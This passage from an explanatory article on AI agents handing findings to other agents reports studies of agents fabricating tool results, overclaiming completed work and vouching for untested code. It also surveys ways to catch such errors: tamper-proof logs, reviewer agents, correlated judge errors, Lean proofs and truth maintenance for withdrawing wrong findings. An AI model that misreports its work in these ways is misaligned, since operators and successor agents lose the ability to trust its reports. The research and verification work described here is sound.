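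The study counts a response as dishonest if the model gives a value that the result doesn't support, or if it declines and blames a rule or limitation that doesn't exist. Examples include inventing a balance, reporting a corrupted string as the balance, and treating missing data as "none". The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was dishonest in 10.17% of cases with a neutral prompt and in 14.10% when told to base its answer on the tool's value. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the rate was 24.67%, though that figure comes from a simpler test procedure. These rates give the paper's overall range of 10–25%.

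The kind of failure mattered more than the prompt. These are the rates with the instruction to rely on the tool's value:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Status "error": server error or timeout | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", value redacted | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value corrupted | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value out of date or expired | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", expected field missing | 14.0% |
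| Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The model reported the failure reliably when the tool signalled an error, but much less reliably when it had to recognise that a result marked "ok" was useless.

Suppose agent A searches the secrets store for the key K1 without permission to see the keys, and the store returns "ok" with an empty list. A could then write that the store doesn't contain K1. The transcript would show a successful search, so agent B wouldn't find a missing step if it only counted tool calls.

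The result comes mainly from one older, small model using simulated tools. Three other models, also small or open-weight, showed the same general pattern. The judge was from the same model family as the main model, and the researchers checked its labels against a person's on only 30 items. The difference between signalled and unsignalled failures is probably too large for judging errors to explain, but the exact rates may differ for current models.

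### Completion claims in longer projects

An agent that works for hours has more to report and more chances to get it wrong. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new agents, add features to existing ones or improve an existing agent's score, with time limits of 5 to 16 hours. They compared the coding agents' final reports with their recorded actions, the files they delivered and the feedback they received. They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it.

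Six of the 42 final reports on new agents were unsupported, as were 3 of the 19 on score improvements. All nine were among the 40 reports in which agents claimed to have completed the work. None of the other 21, in which agents admitted partial completion or failure, was contradicted.

In four of the six cases on new agents, the builder vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had tested. The transcript contains many real tests, so a successor reading it could wrongly conclude that the delivered file had been tested.

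For the feature-adding tasks, the researchers checked what the modified agents reported when they ran. In 13 of the 33 projects that delivered a modified agent, the agent reported an outcome that contradicted its own log or stored state on at least one of six test cases. One agent reported that a file change had been applied exactly once, when the log showed that it had never been applied.

In eleven of the projects to build a new agent, the agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples, but these eleven agents averaged only 9.9 on hidden cases. A builder that reported its visible score would not have overclaimed, but if it concluded from those real tests that the agent was ready to use, it would have been wrong.

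*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examines messages meant for other agents. Agents in one working multi-agent system had announced ten fixes, and 40% of the claims about code failed a check of whether the named code existed and whether the program used it. An agent that reads such an announcement may skip its own precautions because it believes a safeguard is active. In two cases the fix was not in the named file, but the check did not show whether the agent had edited the wrong file or written the wrong filename. The percentage is weak evidence about agents elsewhere because it comes from ten claims in one system.

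### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader can't check the work behind a convincing summary, claiming to have completed a task scores as well as completing it and takes less effort. A candid report of partial work might even score lower. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false reports would appear only on longer, more tedious tasks.

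They tested neither version. OpenAI has attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. That doesn't refute the explanation, since the models' rate without such training is unknown and a tedious task differs from an impossible one.

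Sethi and colleagues tested the effect of an explicit failure signal by changing what the tool returned while keeping the prompt the same. They also asked the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, which cut dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without asking for a label, reduced the rate only to between 4.51% and 6.54%. The researchers conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. However, the labeling instruction also listed the kinds of result that count as failures, which may explain part of the improvement.

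A missing signal explains the misleading reports on file reviews less fully. No tool had failed, and agents had been asked to describe the scope of their reviews, which gave them an obvious place to admit a gap. Still, an unopened file produces no error message. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether a running list of unopened files would have made the reports more accurate. Among the six models in the delegation experiment, the more capable ones were no less likely to mislead when a review was incomplete.

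### How far the rates apply

Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaims. They developed the scenarios mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. Five scenarios can't represent all agent work. Only vetted researchers will have access to the test materials.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. It assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same label every time for 91.1% of the runs, which shows that it is consistent but not that it is accurate. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, so they affect the 80.4% figure less than the 52.8% figure.

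User complaints can't give a general rate either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports that false accounts of an agent's actions make up 10.3% of 6,623 failures described on Reddit. That is a share of complaints, and people can complain only about failures they notice. Experienced users surveyed for the same study rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice.

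B therefore shouldn't treat 67.9% as the chance that A skipped a file. A had only 40 files, and one command could search them all. OverclaimBench's measure of coverage would also need changing for this task, because a search for K1 that finds nothing may print none of a file's lines, and the file would then count as untouched even though A had searched it properly.

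## Checking a finding before building on it

Agent B can check A's report about K1 before acting on it. The checks range from running a script that counts log entries to repeating all of the work. The table lists them roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What goes in | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with the tool log | The report and a log of tool calls | The agent took the steps it reported | Wrong conclusions from real steps |
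| Reopen the cited evidence | The finding and the files or results it cites | The evidence exists and supports the finding | Anything the agent did not look at or did not cite |
| Rerun a test | The test and the current version of what it tests | The result holds now | Cases the test does not cover |
| Have a second agent review the finding | The finding, its evidence and the method | Another reader finds no fault | Mistakes that both agents tend to make |
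| Redo the work | The original question | A separate attempt gives the same answer | Faults in the question, and shared mistakes |
| Check a formal proof | A statement and a proof in a formal language | The statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement means what its author intended |

### Comparing the report with the tool log

Suppose A records that the text "K1" occurs in none of the 40 configuration files. B runs a script that searches the tool calls in A's session for each of the 40 filenames in the record, and finds that A opened only 36 of the files. A had no evidence about the other four, so the finding is unsupported, though it could still be true. B opens those four and finds that the refunds service signs its messages with K1. Revoking the key based on A's record would have broken that service.

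If none of the four files had mentioned K1, the claim would have been true, but B would have had to cite its own reading of those files as part of the evidence. A mismatch in the log can also be a false alarm, because one command can search a whole folder without naming any of its files. A simple script would then report that A had opened none of the 40 files.

The comparison is worth little if A wrote the log itself. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a way to obtain a log that does not depend on the agent. Their Agent Execution Record is a set of files in which an agent describes each step of an investigation, including the tool it called, the input, the output and its own account of its reasoning. Meanwhile, three programs record what the agent does:

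- A proxy in front of each tool server copies every request and response.
- A hook in the command shell logs each command and its arguments before the command runs.
- A file watcher logs every file that appears, changes or disappears in the agent's working folders.

The agent can read these logs but can't change them. After the session, a script that Vispute and Kadam call the reconciler compares them with the agent's own record. It looks for reported steps with no matching call, which suggest fabrication, and for calls with no reported step, which the agent may have hidden. It also compares each tool's name and input. In an example from their deployment, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region, but the call it had sent named Ashburn, a mismatch that a check that only counted searches would have missed.

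The reconciler then writes a fidelity score between 0 and 1 into the record. The score combines how fully the record covers the logged calls, how often the tool names match, and the rates of fabricated and hidden calls. Vispute and Kadam give no formula for combining them, and a single number could mislead B anyway. If the score were the share of reported steps with a matching call, A would score 0.9 for 36 files out of 40, even though one of the missing four showed that the finding was false. The list of unmatched steps would be more useful to B than the score.

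The three logs also have gaps. The file watcher records changes to files but not reads, and a script that opens 40 files may appear in the shell log as one command. An early deployment on an agent that diagnoses system failures informed the design, but the paper mostly describes tests that Vispute and Kadam plan to run. It gives no average fidelity scores, and nobody has yet shown that findings with high scores are more often correct.

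Some claims are too vague for a script to check, so an operator might ask a language model to compare the report with the transcript. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on runs by three small open models. In many of the tasks, the agent could not obtain a file it needed. The researchers labelled 940 of 3,210 runs as unfaithful because the final report wrongly implied that the agent had completed the task as required.

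Two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, then tried to identify such runs in a held-out part of the collection. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. F1, which is 1 for a perfect judge, combines the share of unfaithful reports that the judge caught with the share of reports it flagged that were actually unfaithful. Giving a judge the whole transcript was no more helpful than giving it only the last 30%. On one agent's runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.62 with the whole transcript and 0.70 with only the final report and the agent's files. Xu and colleagues suspect that irrelevant material in the transcript distracts the judge. A detector they trained on the agents' internal activations did better, at 0.79 to 0.80, but a successor rarely has access to those activations.

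Newer judge models may well do better, but a script is cheaper and easier to trust when it can check an agent's claim by counting.

### Reopening the evidence and rerunning a test

A matching log shows that A ran a search, but A may have misread the result. B can read the search output that A cited. It might contain a "permission denied" line that A counted as no match.

An empty result can also come from looking in the wrong place. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* includes extracts from a real investigation in which AI agents examined a security alert. One analyst agent failed to find a process because it used the wrong field name, and missed several commands because it searched the wrong path. Such searches could match the log and still be useless as evidence. B therefore has to check what A searched for and where, as well as what came back.

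This check covers only what A cited. If A had cited 36 correct search results, B could have confirmed them all without noticing that four files were missing.

If B reran A's search on the current files, it would find any use of K1 added since A looked. Rerunning a test also catches an agent that tested one version of a program and delivered another, as happened in the agent-building projects that Wang, Qian and colleagues studied. However, a rerun still can't detect what the original search couldn't, such as uses of K1 under older labels. B can at least check that the search can find K1 at all by adding K1 to a copy of a configuration file and searching that copy.

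A program can pass a test and still contain a serious error. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote the same missile-defence program. They used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language to attempt the program, and 48 of the results passed 200 random tests. When they ran those 48 programs on a million more random inputs, 21 failed at least once. Most of the faulty programs failed on several hundred inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469.

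A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Rerunning those tests would not reveal the fault, because the program would normally give the same answers. B would need new tests, preferably aimed at the cases that are hardest to get right.

### Review by a second agent

In Slack's security-investigation system, an agent called the Director decides which questions to ask. Several Expert agents query the data and report findings, and another agent, the Critic, reviews those findings. The Experts must cite the tool calls behind their findings. The Critic receives a summary of all the Experts' findings, along with tools for opening any cited call and its result. It can also see which tools each Expert had, so it can notice when the Director asked an Expert a question that the Expert had no way to answer.

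The Critic gives each finding a score on a five-level scale. Slack reports how 170,000 findings were distributed:

| Score | Label | Evidence for the finding | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources, with nothing against it | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source corroborates it | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | Mixed | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | Poor | 10.4% |
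| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | None, or the Expert misread it | 15.4% |

About a quarter of the findings scored below "plausible". Slack doesn't compare the scores with known correct answers, so this figure doesn't measure how often the Experts were wrong. Slack acknowledges that a language model's review could give false assurance. It uses a stronger model for the Critic than for the Experts, which is affordable because the Critic reads only the findings and selected evidence. It also limits the Critic to judging the findings it receives, since models are more likely to invent things when asked broad, open-ended questions.

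In a separate step, the Critic combines the credible findings into a timeline and drops those that don't fit. Slack argues that an invented event can survive this step only if it fits the evidence better than the real events it competes with. The same step could also remove a true finding that contradicts the others. If 39 reports recorded that a service had stopped using K1 and one showed that the refunds service still used it, that one would be the most important. But the Critic also lists up to three gaps in the timeline, so the Director can follow up on missing evidence.

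In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single review found 20% to 40% of planted errors on average, depending on the reviewing model and the set-up. The test used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five errors. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced all 30 pieces.

One Claude review in a fresh session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, rather than because the models were different. Asking Claude for a second review in the session that had produced the work gave significantly worse results than starting a fresh session.

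The reviewers found 35–58% of the factual errors but only 14–21% of the missing functions in the four set-ups for which Song lists these rates. Four unread files are a similar omission, so it is safer to detect them with a script than to rely on a reviewer. Most of the reviewers' comments matched none of the planted errors, though some may have identified other real faults.

These percentages are rough. Song worked alone, a program decided which comments matched which errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The results also varied between runs, with mixed pairs finding 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews finding 30.0% to 42.7%.

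### Redoing the work

B could also give the original question to another agent, without showing it A's answer, and compare the results. This takes about as much work as the first attempt. Agreement is reassuring only if the two agents would not have made the same mistake.

The 48 programs in the missile-defence experiment often made the same mistake. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 115 of the million inputs, but they did so on 429. The most common error was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer. The error appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems.

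Ron and colleagues then combined the programs into all 17,296 possible groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. One very poor program had caused more than half of all the failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. But when two members shared the circle error, the majority answer was wrong, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Redoing the work therefore guards well against an occasional bad result, but less well against a shared misunderstanding.

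If B asks another agent to search the same 40 files for "K1", that agent will find the use that A missed, but it will repeat any fault in the method. B would learn more by asking which services use K1 and leaving the method open. The agent might examine the systems that receive signed messages, since their logs may show which keys they have recently accepted. A service that loads K1 from the central secrets store would appear in those logs even if no configuration file mentions the key. This method might miss a service that runs only once a quarter, but its gaps differ from those of a file search.

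### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Multiplying the agent's error rate by the checker's can understate how many errors get through, because there may be errors the checker cannot see. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the problem. The agent that produces the findings is wrong 10% of the time, and the checker misses 20% of the errors it can see.

| Out of 1,000 findings | Checker can see every error | Half the errors are invisible to both |
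|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the check | 100 | 100 |
| Invisible to the checker | 0 | 50 |
| Visible and caught | 80 | 40 |
| Visible but missed | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong after the check | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |

With the shared blind spot, three times as many wrong findings get through. A second checker of the same kind would reduce the 2% to 0.4%, but the 6% only to 5.2%. The second figure stays above 5% however many such checkers the operator adds. An operator could easily overlook this, because if the planted errors used to test the checker happen to be of the visible kind, it will catch 80% of them with or without the blind spot.

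Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a higher rate of agreement on wrong answers, 87%, in a similar test. In that test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

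Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which response was better in 400 pairs. They were right about 92% of the time. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges a group is worth, where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation:

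effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these judges, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) is about 1.4, so three matching votes from three companies carry not much more statistical information than one. If the 64% also applied to findings, which nobody has shown, and the first agent were wrong 10% of the time, a checker would leave 6.4% of findings wrong.

Choosing the better of two responses is a different task from checking a finding against a file. Models can also make the same errors without sharing blind spots, because some questions are hard. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the strong models, the correlation among six of them, including three Gemini models, fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. Mistakes in the reference answers could also raise the correlation, because accurate judges would all appear to be wrong on the same pairs.

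Using a different model can still help. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check wrong answers to questions about medical images in a fresh session, without being told which model had written them. The models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. But a different model is not much use as a checker if it makes too many mistakes of its own. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, strong and weak judges shared few errors (the average correlation was 0.07), yet adding five weaker judges to the six strong ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three judges from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%.

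Even a different type of software may make some of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge. For K1, giving the checker different evidence, such as the receiving systems' logs, would probably help more than changing the model.

### When a check is worth its cost

An operator can't afford every check on every finding. A simple rule compares the expected saving from a check with its cost:

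chance that the finding is wrong × chance that the check detects the error × loss if the error goes undetected > cost of the check

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A's finding about K1 has a 10% chance of being wrong and that a wrong revocation would cost the company $20,000. A review by a second agent costs $5 and catches 30% of errors, roughly the middle of Song's range. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.30 × $20,000 = $600, far more than the review costs. Even if only one such finding in 1,000 were wrong, the expected saving would be $6, still more than the $5 cost.

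The company could then pay an engineer $800 to redo the work. About 7% of findings are still wrong after the review. If the engineer would catch 60% of those errors, the expected saving is 0.07 × 0.60 × $20,000 = $840, slightly more than the check costs. If the engineer would use the same search as A, and so share its blind spots and catch only 30%, the expected saving is $420 and the company would lose money on the check.

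The cost of a check should include the time spent on false alarms, which could easily be worth more than $5 if the reviewer makes many unfounded comments. The loss should include only what the company would save by catching the error now. If B can restore K1 within a minute, the loss may be small. It will be larger if the revocation is permanent or if several other agents are about to build on the finding.

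The chance of error is the hardest number to obtain. The overclaiming rates that Smyth and colleagues measured are no substitute for it, but an operator can estimate its own rate by having someone thoroughly redo a random sample of findings, using different evidence where possible. The same sample would also show how many errors the quicker checks miss. Until then, it makes sense to compare every report with its log, which takes almost no time, and to reserve the slower checks for actions that are hard to undo.

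### A result that strangers can check

In mathematics, an agent can hand over a result that its successor can check without trusting the agent. It can do this in Lean, a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs for a computer to check. The agent writes the claim as a formal statement and adds a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and results it has already checked.

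The successor doesn't need a transcript in this case, because it doesn't matter how the first agent found the proof or whether it described its work honestly. Finding a proof and writing it in Lean can take a lot of work, so this method comes last in the table. But the producer does most of that work once, and anyone who has the file can then repeat the check with little effort.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Outsiders don't have access to the model, so they can't use it to redo the work, but they can check the Lean proofs on their own computers.

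They have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs by reading the arguments. OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. Lean is good at catching sign errors. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version at that point, and that OpenAI plans to add more. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that researchers have called for independent verification.

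Even a proof that Lean accepts may not establish what its author intended, because Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, not against the sentence in the manuscript. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0. An author who forgets this can prove something quite different from the intended claim. An author can also include an assumption that nothing satisfies, in which case the statement is true but applies to no real case.

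The same thing could happen with K1. Suppose an agent writes the formal statement "no service on this list uses K1", but a bug in the program that fills the list has left it empty. The statement is true of an empty list, so Lean would accept a very short proof. A person who read only the statement and the word "verified" might conclude that the key was safe to revoke.

Someone who understands the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement, including its definitions, with the intended claim. This is usually much less work than checking the proof by hand, though in advanced mathematics the definitions can be long. That person should also have Lean list the axioms the result depends on, because an author can add an unproved assumption as an axiom. If a second model does the comparison, it may misread the claim in the same way as the model that wrote the formal statement.

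Most findings that agents hand over are facts about the world, such as which services a company runs, and these can't be proved in Lean. Someone could use Lean to prove that the program B uses to revoke keys never removes any key except the one it receives as input. B would still have to check the files, the secrets store and the receiving systems to find out whether K1 is safe to revoke.

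## Correcting work that rests on a wrong finding

Agent B's check showed that the refunds service still uses K1, so A's finding is false. By then, one agent has planned to revoke K1, another has scheduled its removal from the vault (the company's central secrets store), and the security team has approved the revocation. Deleting A's finding from the shared store would leave all these entries in place. As *MAP-Graph* (2026) points out, a record's content does not show that something it derives from has been withdrawn.

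### How errors get into later tasks

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, where an existing error affects what an agent does, from reproduction, where the agent's work then leads to a new record that contains the error. *Hippo* (2026) provides an example of propagation. A web agent had to list the projects with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed, and the correct answer was "N/A". The component that wrote lessons for later tasks could see this answer and stored the advice to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. Agents on three related tasks retrieved the lesson and returned "N/A" although there were projects to list, and all eight attempts at each task failed. In a later version, the lesson explained how to sort the projects and check their stars, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The developers had changed two things at once, so the comparison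 doesn't show which one helped.

*MemDoctor* (2026) inserted wrong values into an agent's memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted records remained, and 97% of the agent's wrong answers cited a distorted record. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when other records or images did. Keeping the original evidence therefore limits the damage from an error nobody has found yet.

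A store can fill with false records even without an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent repeatedly read some records from a store, answered a question and added a record of its own. In some runs, 99% of the records in the store were false by the end, although the agent had written every false record added after the start in good faith.

### Storing the reasons for a conclusion

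A truth maintenance system is a program that records the reasons for each conclusion so that it can withdraw the conclusion when those reasons no longer hold. Despite its name, it checks only whether a conclusion has support and can't determine whether the premises are true.

Jon Doyle described an influential version in 1979, which de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, summarises. Each statement has a node, which is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). "Out" does not mean false. It means that the system has no valid reason to believe the statement. A reason, or justification, has two lists of nodes:

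justification valid = every node on the inlist is in, and every node on the outlist is out

A statement is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid. The outlist lets an agent believe a statement until evidence against it turns up. A's finding "no service uses K1" could have "A searched all 40 files and found no K1" on its inlist and "a service is known to use K1" on its outlist.

Doyle's system rules out circular support by requiring every chain of reasons to rest on something outside the chain. Without this rule, if somebody recorded a third agent's unchecked "confirmed: K1 is unused" as a further reason for A's finding, each statement would support the other, and both would still be accepted after the original evidence was lost.

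In simplified form, a correction works like this:

1. Add the new evidence as a node with its own justification.
2. Find every justification that has the changed node on either list, and test whether it is still valid.
3. If a conclusion has lost its justification, look for another valid one that does not depend on the conclusion itself.
4. If there is one, leave the conclusion in. Otherwise, mark it out.
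5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every node whose status changed, until nothing changes.

A conclusion can also come back in when a node on its outlist goes out. De Kleer notes that a statement may switch between in and out many times before Doyle's system settles.

### Withdrawing the finding about K1

B adds "the refunds service uses K1", so the program marks "a service is known to use K1" as true. The only justification for A's finding required that statement not to be marked true, so the finding is no longer justified. The program then follows the links to everything that depends on the finding.

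| Conclusion | Recorded reasons | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| No service uses K1 | A's search; no service known to use K1 | Out |
| Security's approval applies | The written approval; no service uses K1 | Out |
| Revoke K1 | No service uses K1; security's approval applies | Out |
| Remove K1 from the vault | No service uses K1 | Out |
| Rotate the new key monthly | Company policy on keys in use | In |

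The monthly rotation plan stands because it never depended on A's finding. If B had deleted everything other agents wrote after the finding, it would have deleted the plan too.

The withdrawn entries stay in the store with their justifications. This saves work if their support returns, but it can also restore a finding that is still unsound. Suppose the refunds service switches to the new key next week and B withdraws its entry about that service. A's finding would be restored, followed by the approval and the plan to revoke K1. But B's check of the tool log showed that A opened only 36 of the 40 files, so B should also withdraw the statement that A searched all 40. If the security team wants its approval to lapse for good once the reason for it has failed, somebody has to record that too.

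Marking an entry as revoked helps only if the store acts on the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five agent-memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the subject. Two systems, one of them only with a non-default setting, returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher. The agents that read these results received only the text of each policy, without the mark, and chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The researchers propose a guard that checks validity on every read and withholds revoked records.

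Marking a finding only as "withdrawn" may also be too crude. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use four states: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. An agent that asks which keys are in use now would get mostly active records, and an investigator who asks what the company believed in March could still get A's finding. On the paper's 300 test questions, switching off the updates to dependent records raised wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance.

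### Keeping several sets of assumptions

Doyle's system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer wanted to compare alternatives side by side, for instance when a fault in an electronic circuit could have several causes. In his system each conclusion carries a label, which lists the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Four assumptions are enough for K1:

- **S:** A's search covered all 40 files.
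- **O:** Services get their keys only from those files.
- **P:** Security's approval applies (treated here as an assumption for simplicity).
- **M:** The policy on monthly rotation is in force.

"No service uses K1" has the label {S, O}, "revoke K1" has {S, O, P}, "remove K1 from the vault" has {S, O} and "rotate the new key monthly" has {M}. If another agent then finds no recent K1 signatures in the receiving systems' logs, this supports A's finding under a different assumption, L, that every service using K1 would appear in those logs. The finding's label becomes {S, O} or {L}, and the label for "revoke K1" becomes {S, O, P} or {L, P}. If S alone were false, the finding would still hold under L, and "revoke K1" would still hold under L and P.

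To update a label, the program does the following:

1. For each justification, take one set from the label of each premise and merge them. Do this for every combination.
2. Delete any merged set that contains a known contradiction.
3. Delete any set that contains another set in the same label, since the extra assumptions are unnecessary.
4. If the label has changed, update every conclusion that depends on it.

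The discovery about the refunds service contradicts what follows from {S, O} and from {L}. De Kleer calls such sets "nogoods". The program deletes every set that contains a nogood, which empties the labels of the first three conclusions and leaves {M} unchanged. S and O can't both be true, but the program doesn't need to identify which is false.

The drawback is that n assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ sets, so 20 assumptions allow more than a million, although most never appear in a label. De Kleer acknowledges that his system takes extra work when a user wants only one solution. A company that needs a single current answer about K1 can manage with Doyle's approach. Labels become more useful when two agents disagree and somebody wants to see which plans would work whichever agent is right.

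### Actions that have already happened

If B had revoked K1 before finding the error, marking "revoke K1" as out would not have restored the key. The store should keep the decision to revoke K1 separate from the event "B revoked K1 at 15:10". The decision would lose its support, but the event would still be true, and other systems would still be rejecting messages from the refunds service because of it.

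B needs to repair the damage, which software engineers call a compensating action. If the key system allows it, B could make K1 valid again. If another agent has already removed K1 from the vault and no copy is left, somebody has to issue a new key to the refunds service and make the receiving systems accept it. Resending all the messages that failed in the meantime might pay some customers twice, so B first has to find out which refunds went through.

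A repair can also do harm. Restoring K1, for example, would give forgers another chance. A repair therefore needs its own justification and approval. It would help if agents recorded, before any risky action, how to reverse it and how long that will remain possible. For K1, this suggests it would be safer for the company to revoke the key first and remove it from the vault only after several weeks without problems.

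### Findings that were true when written

A finding can also become wrong without anyone making a mistake. A may have searched all 40 files correctly on 3 March, and an engineer may have added K1 to one of them on 10 March. The finding is still true of 3 March, but B can't rely on it to revoke the key on 12 March.

A's record pins revision 7c1e of the configuration files, so B can see that a later revision exists. Most changes have nothing to do with K1, so repeating the whole search after each one would be wasteful. If A stored a digest for each file, B could search only the files that had changed. B would also have to compare the list of files, because adding a forty-first file changes none of the old digests.

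An expiry date is useful when nobody can watch the source, as with a statement from a supplier. After that date the finding needs a new check, though it may still be true. The right period depends on how quickly the facts change and how much harm an error would do. If engineers change the configuration files several times a week, an expiry date a month away gives little protection.

When a source changes, the store can also mark everything that depends on it and leave the recheck until somebody needs the result. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the source, version and reason behind each claim, together with any unresolved checks. Software build tools have long rebuilt only the parts affected by a change. *MemShift* (2026) notes that they benefit from this because the rebuild is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A text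 search for K1 is also deterministic, but a model's judgement may not be, so a different answer on the second attempt doesn't prove that the facts have changed.

Checking the result after an action gives some protection against outdated knowledge that nobody has marked as outdated. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience with a task predated a change. When the agents had done the earlier task themselves, they succeeded in 46% of runs. When they instead received a written history in which the agent read back the stored result after saving it, 84% copied that step and 88% succeeded. When the written history left that step out, 58% succeeded. A handoff record that includes a way to confirm the result may therefore help even when its other contents are out of date.

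### Can models tell that a memory is out of date?

Pins and expiry dates work without any understanding of the finding, but often the only sign of a change is a remark about something else. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such cases about everyday life. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day and mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The second statement doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that then plans a bicycle commute has failed to infer that the user can't cycle for now.

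The benchmark has two kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, both statements concern the same attribute, such as a home in Seattle and a new lease in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute affects another, as with the broken leg. The researchers buried each pair of statements in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation and asked three questions per case, 1,200 in all:

- A **direct question** asks whether the old belief still holds.
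- A **false premise** takes the old belief for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user rides every day.
- An **ordinary request** mentions neither statement but depends on the new one, such as a request for this week's commute plan.

The table gives the share of correct answers, with direct conflicts before the slash and propagated conflicts after it.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
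|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

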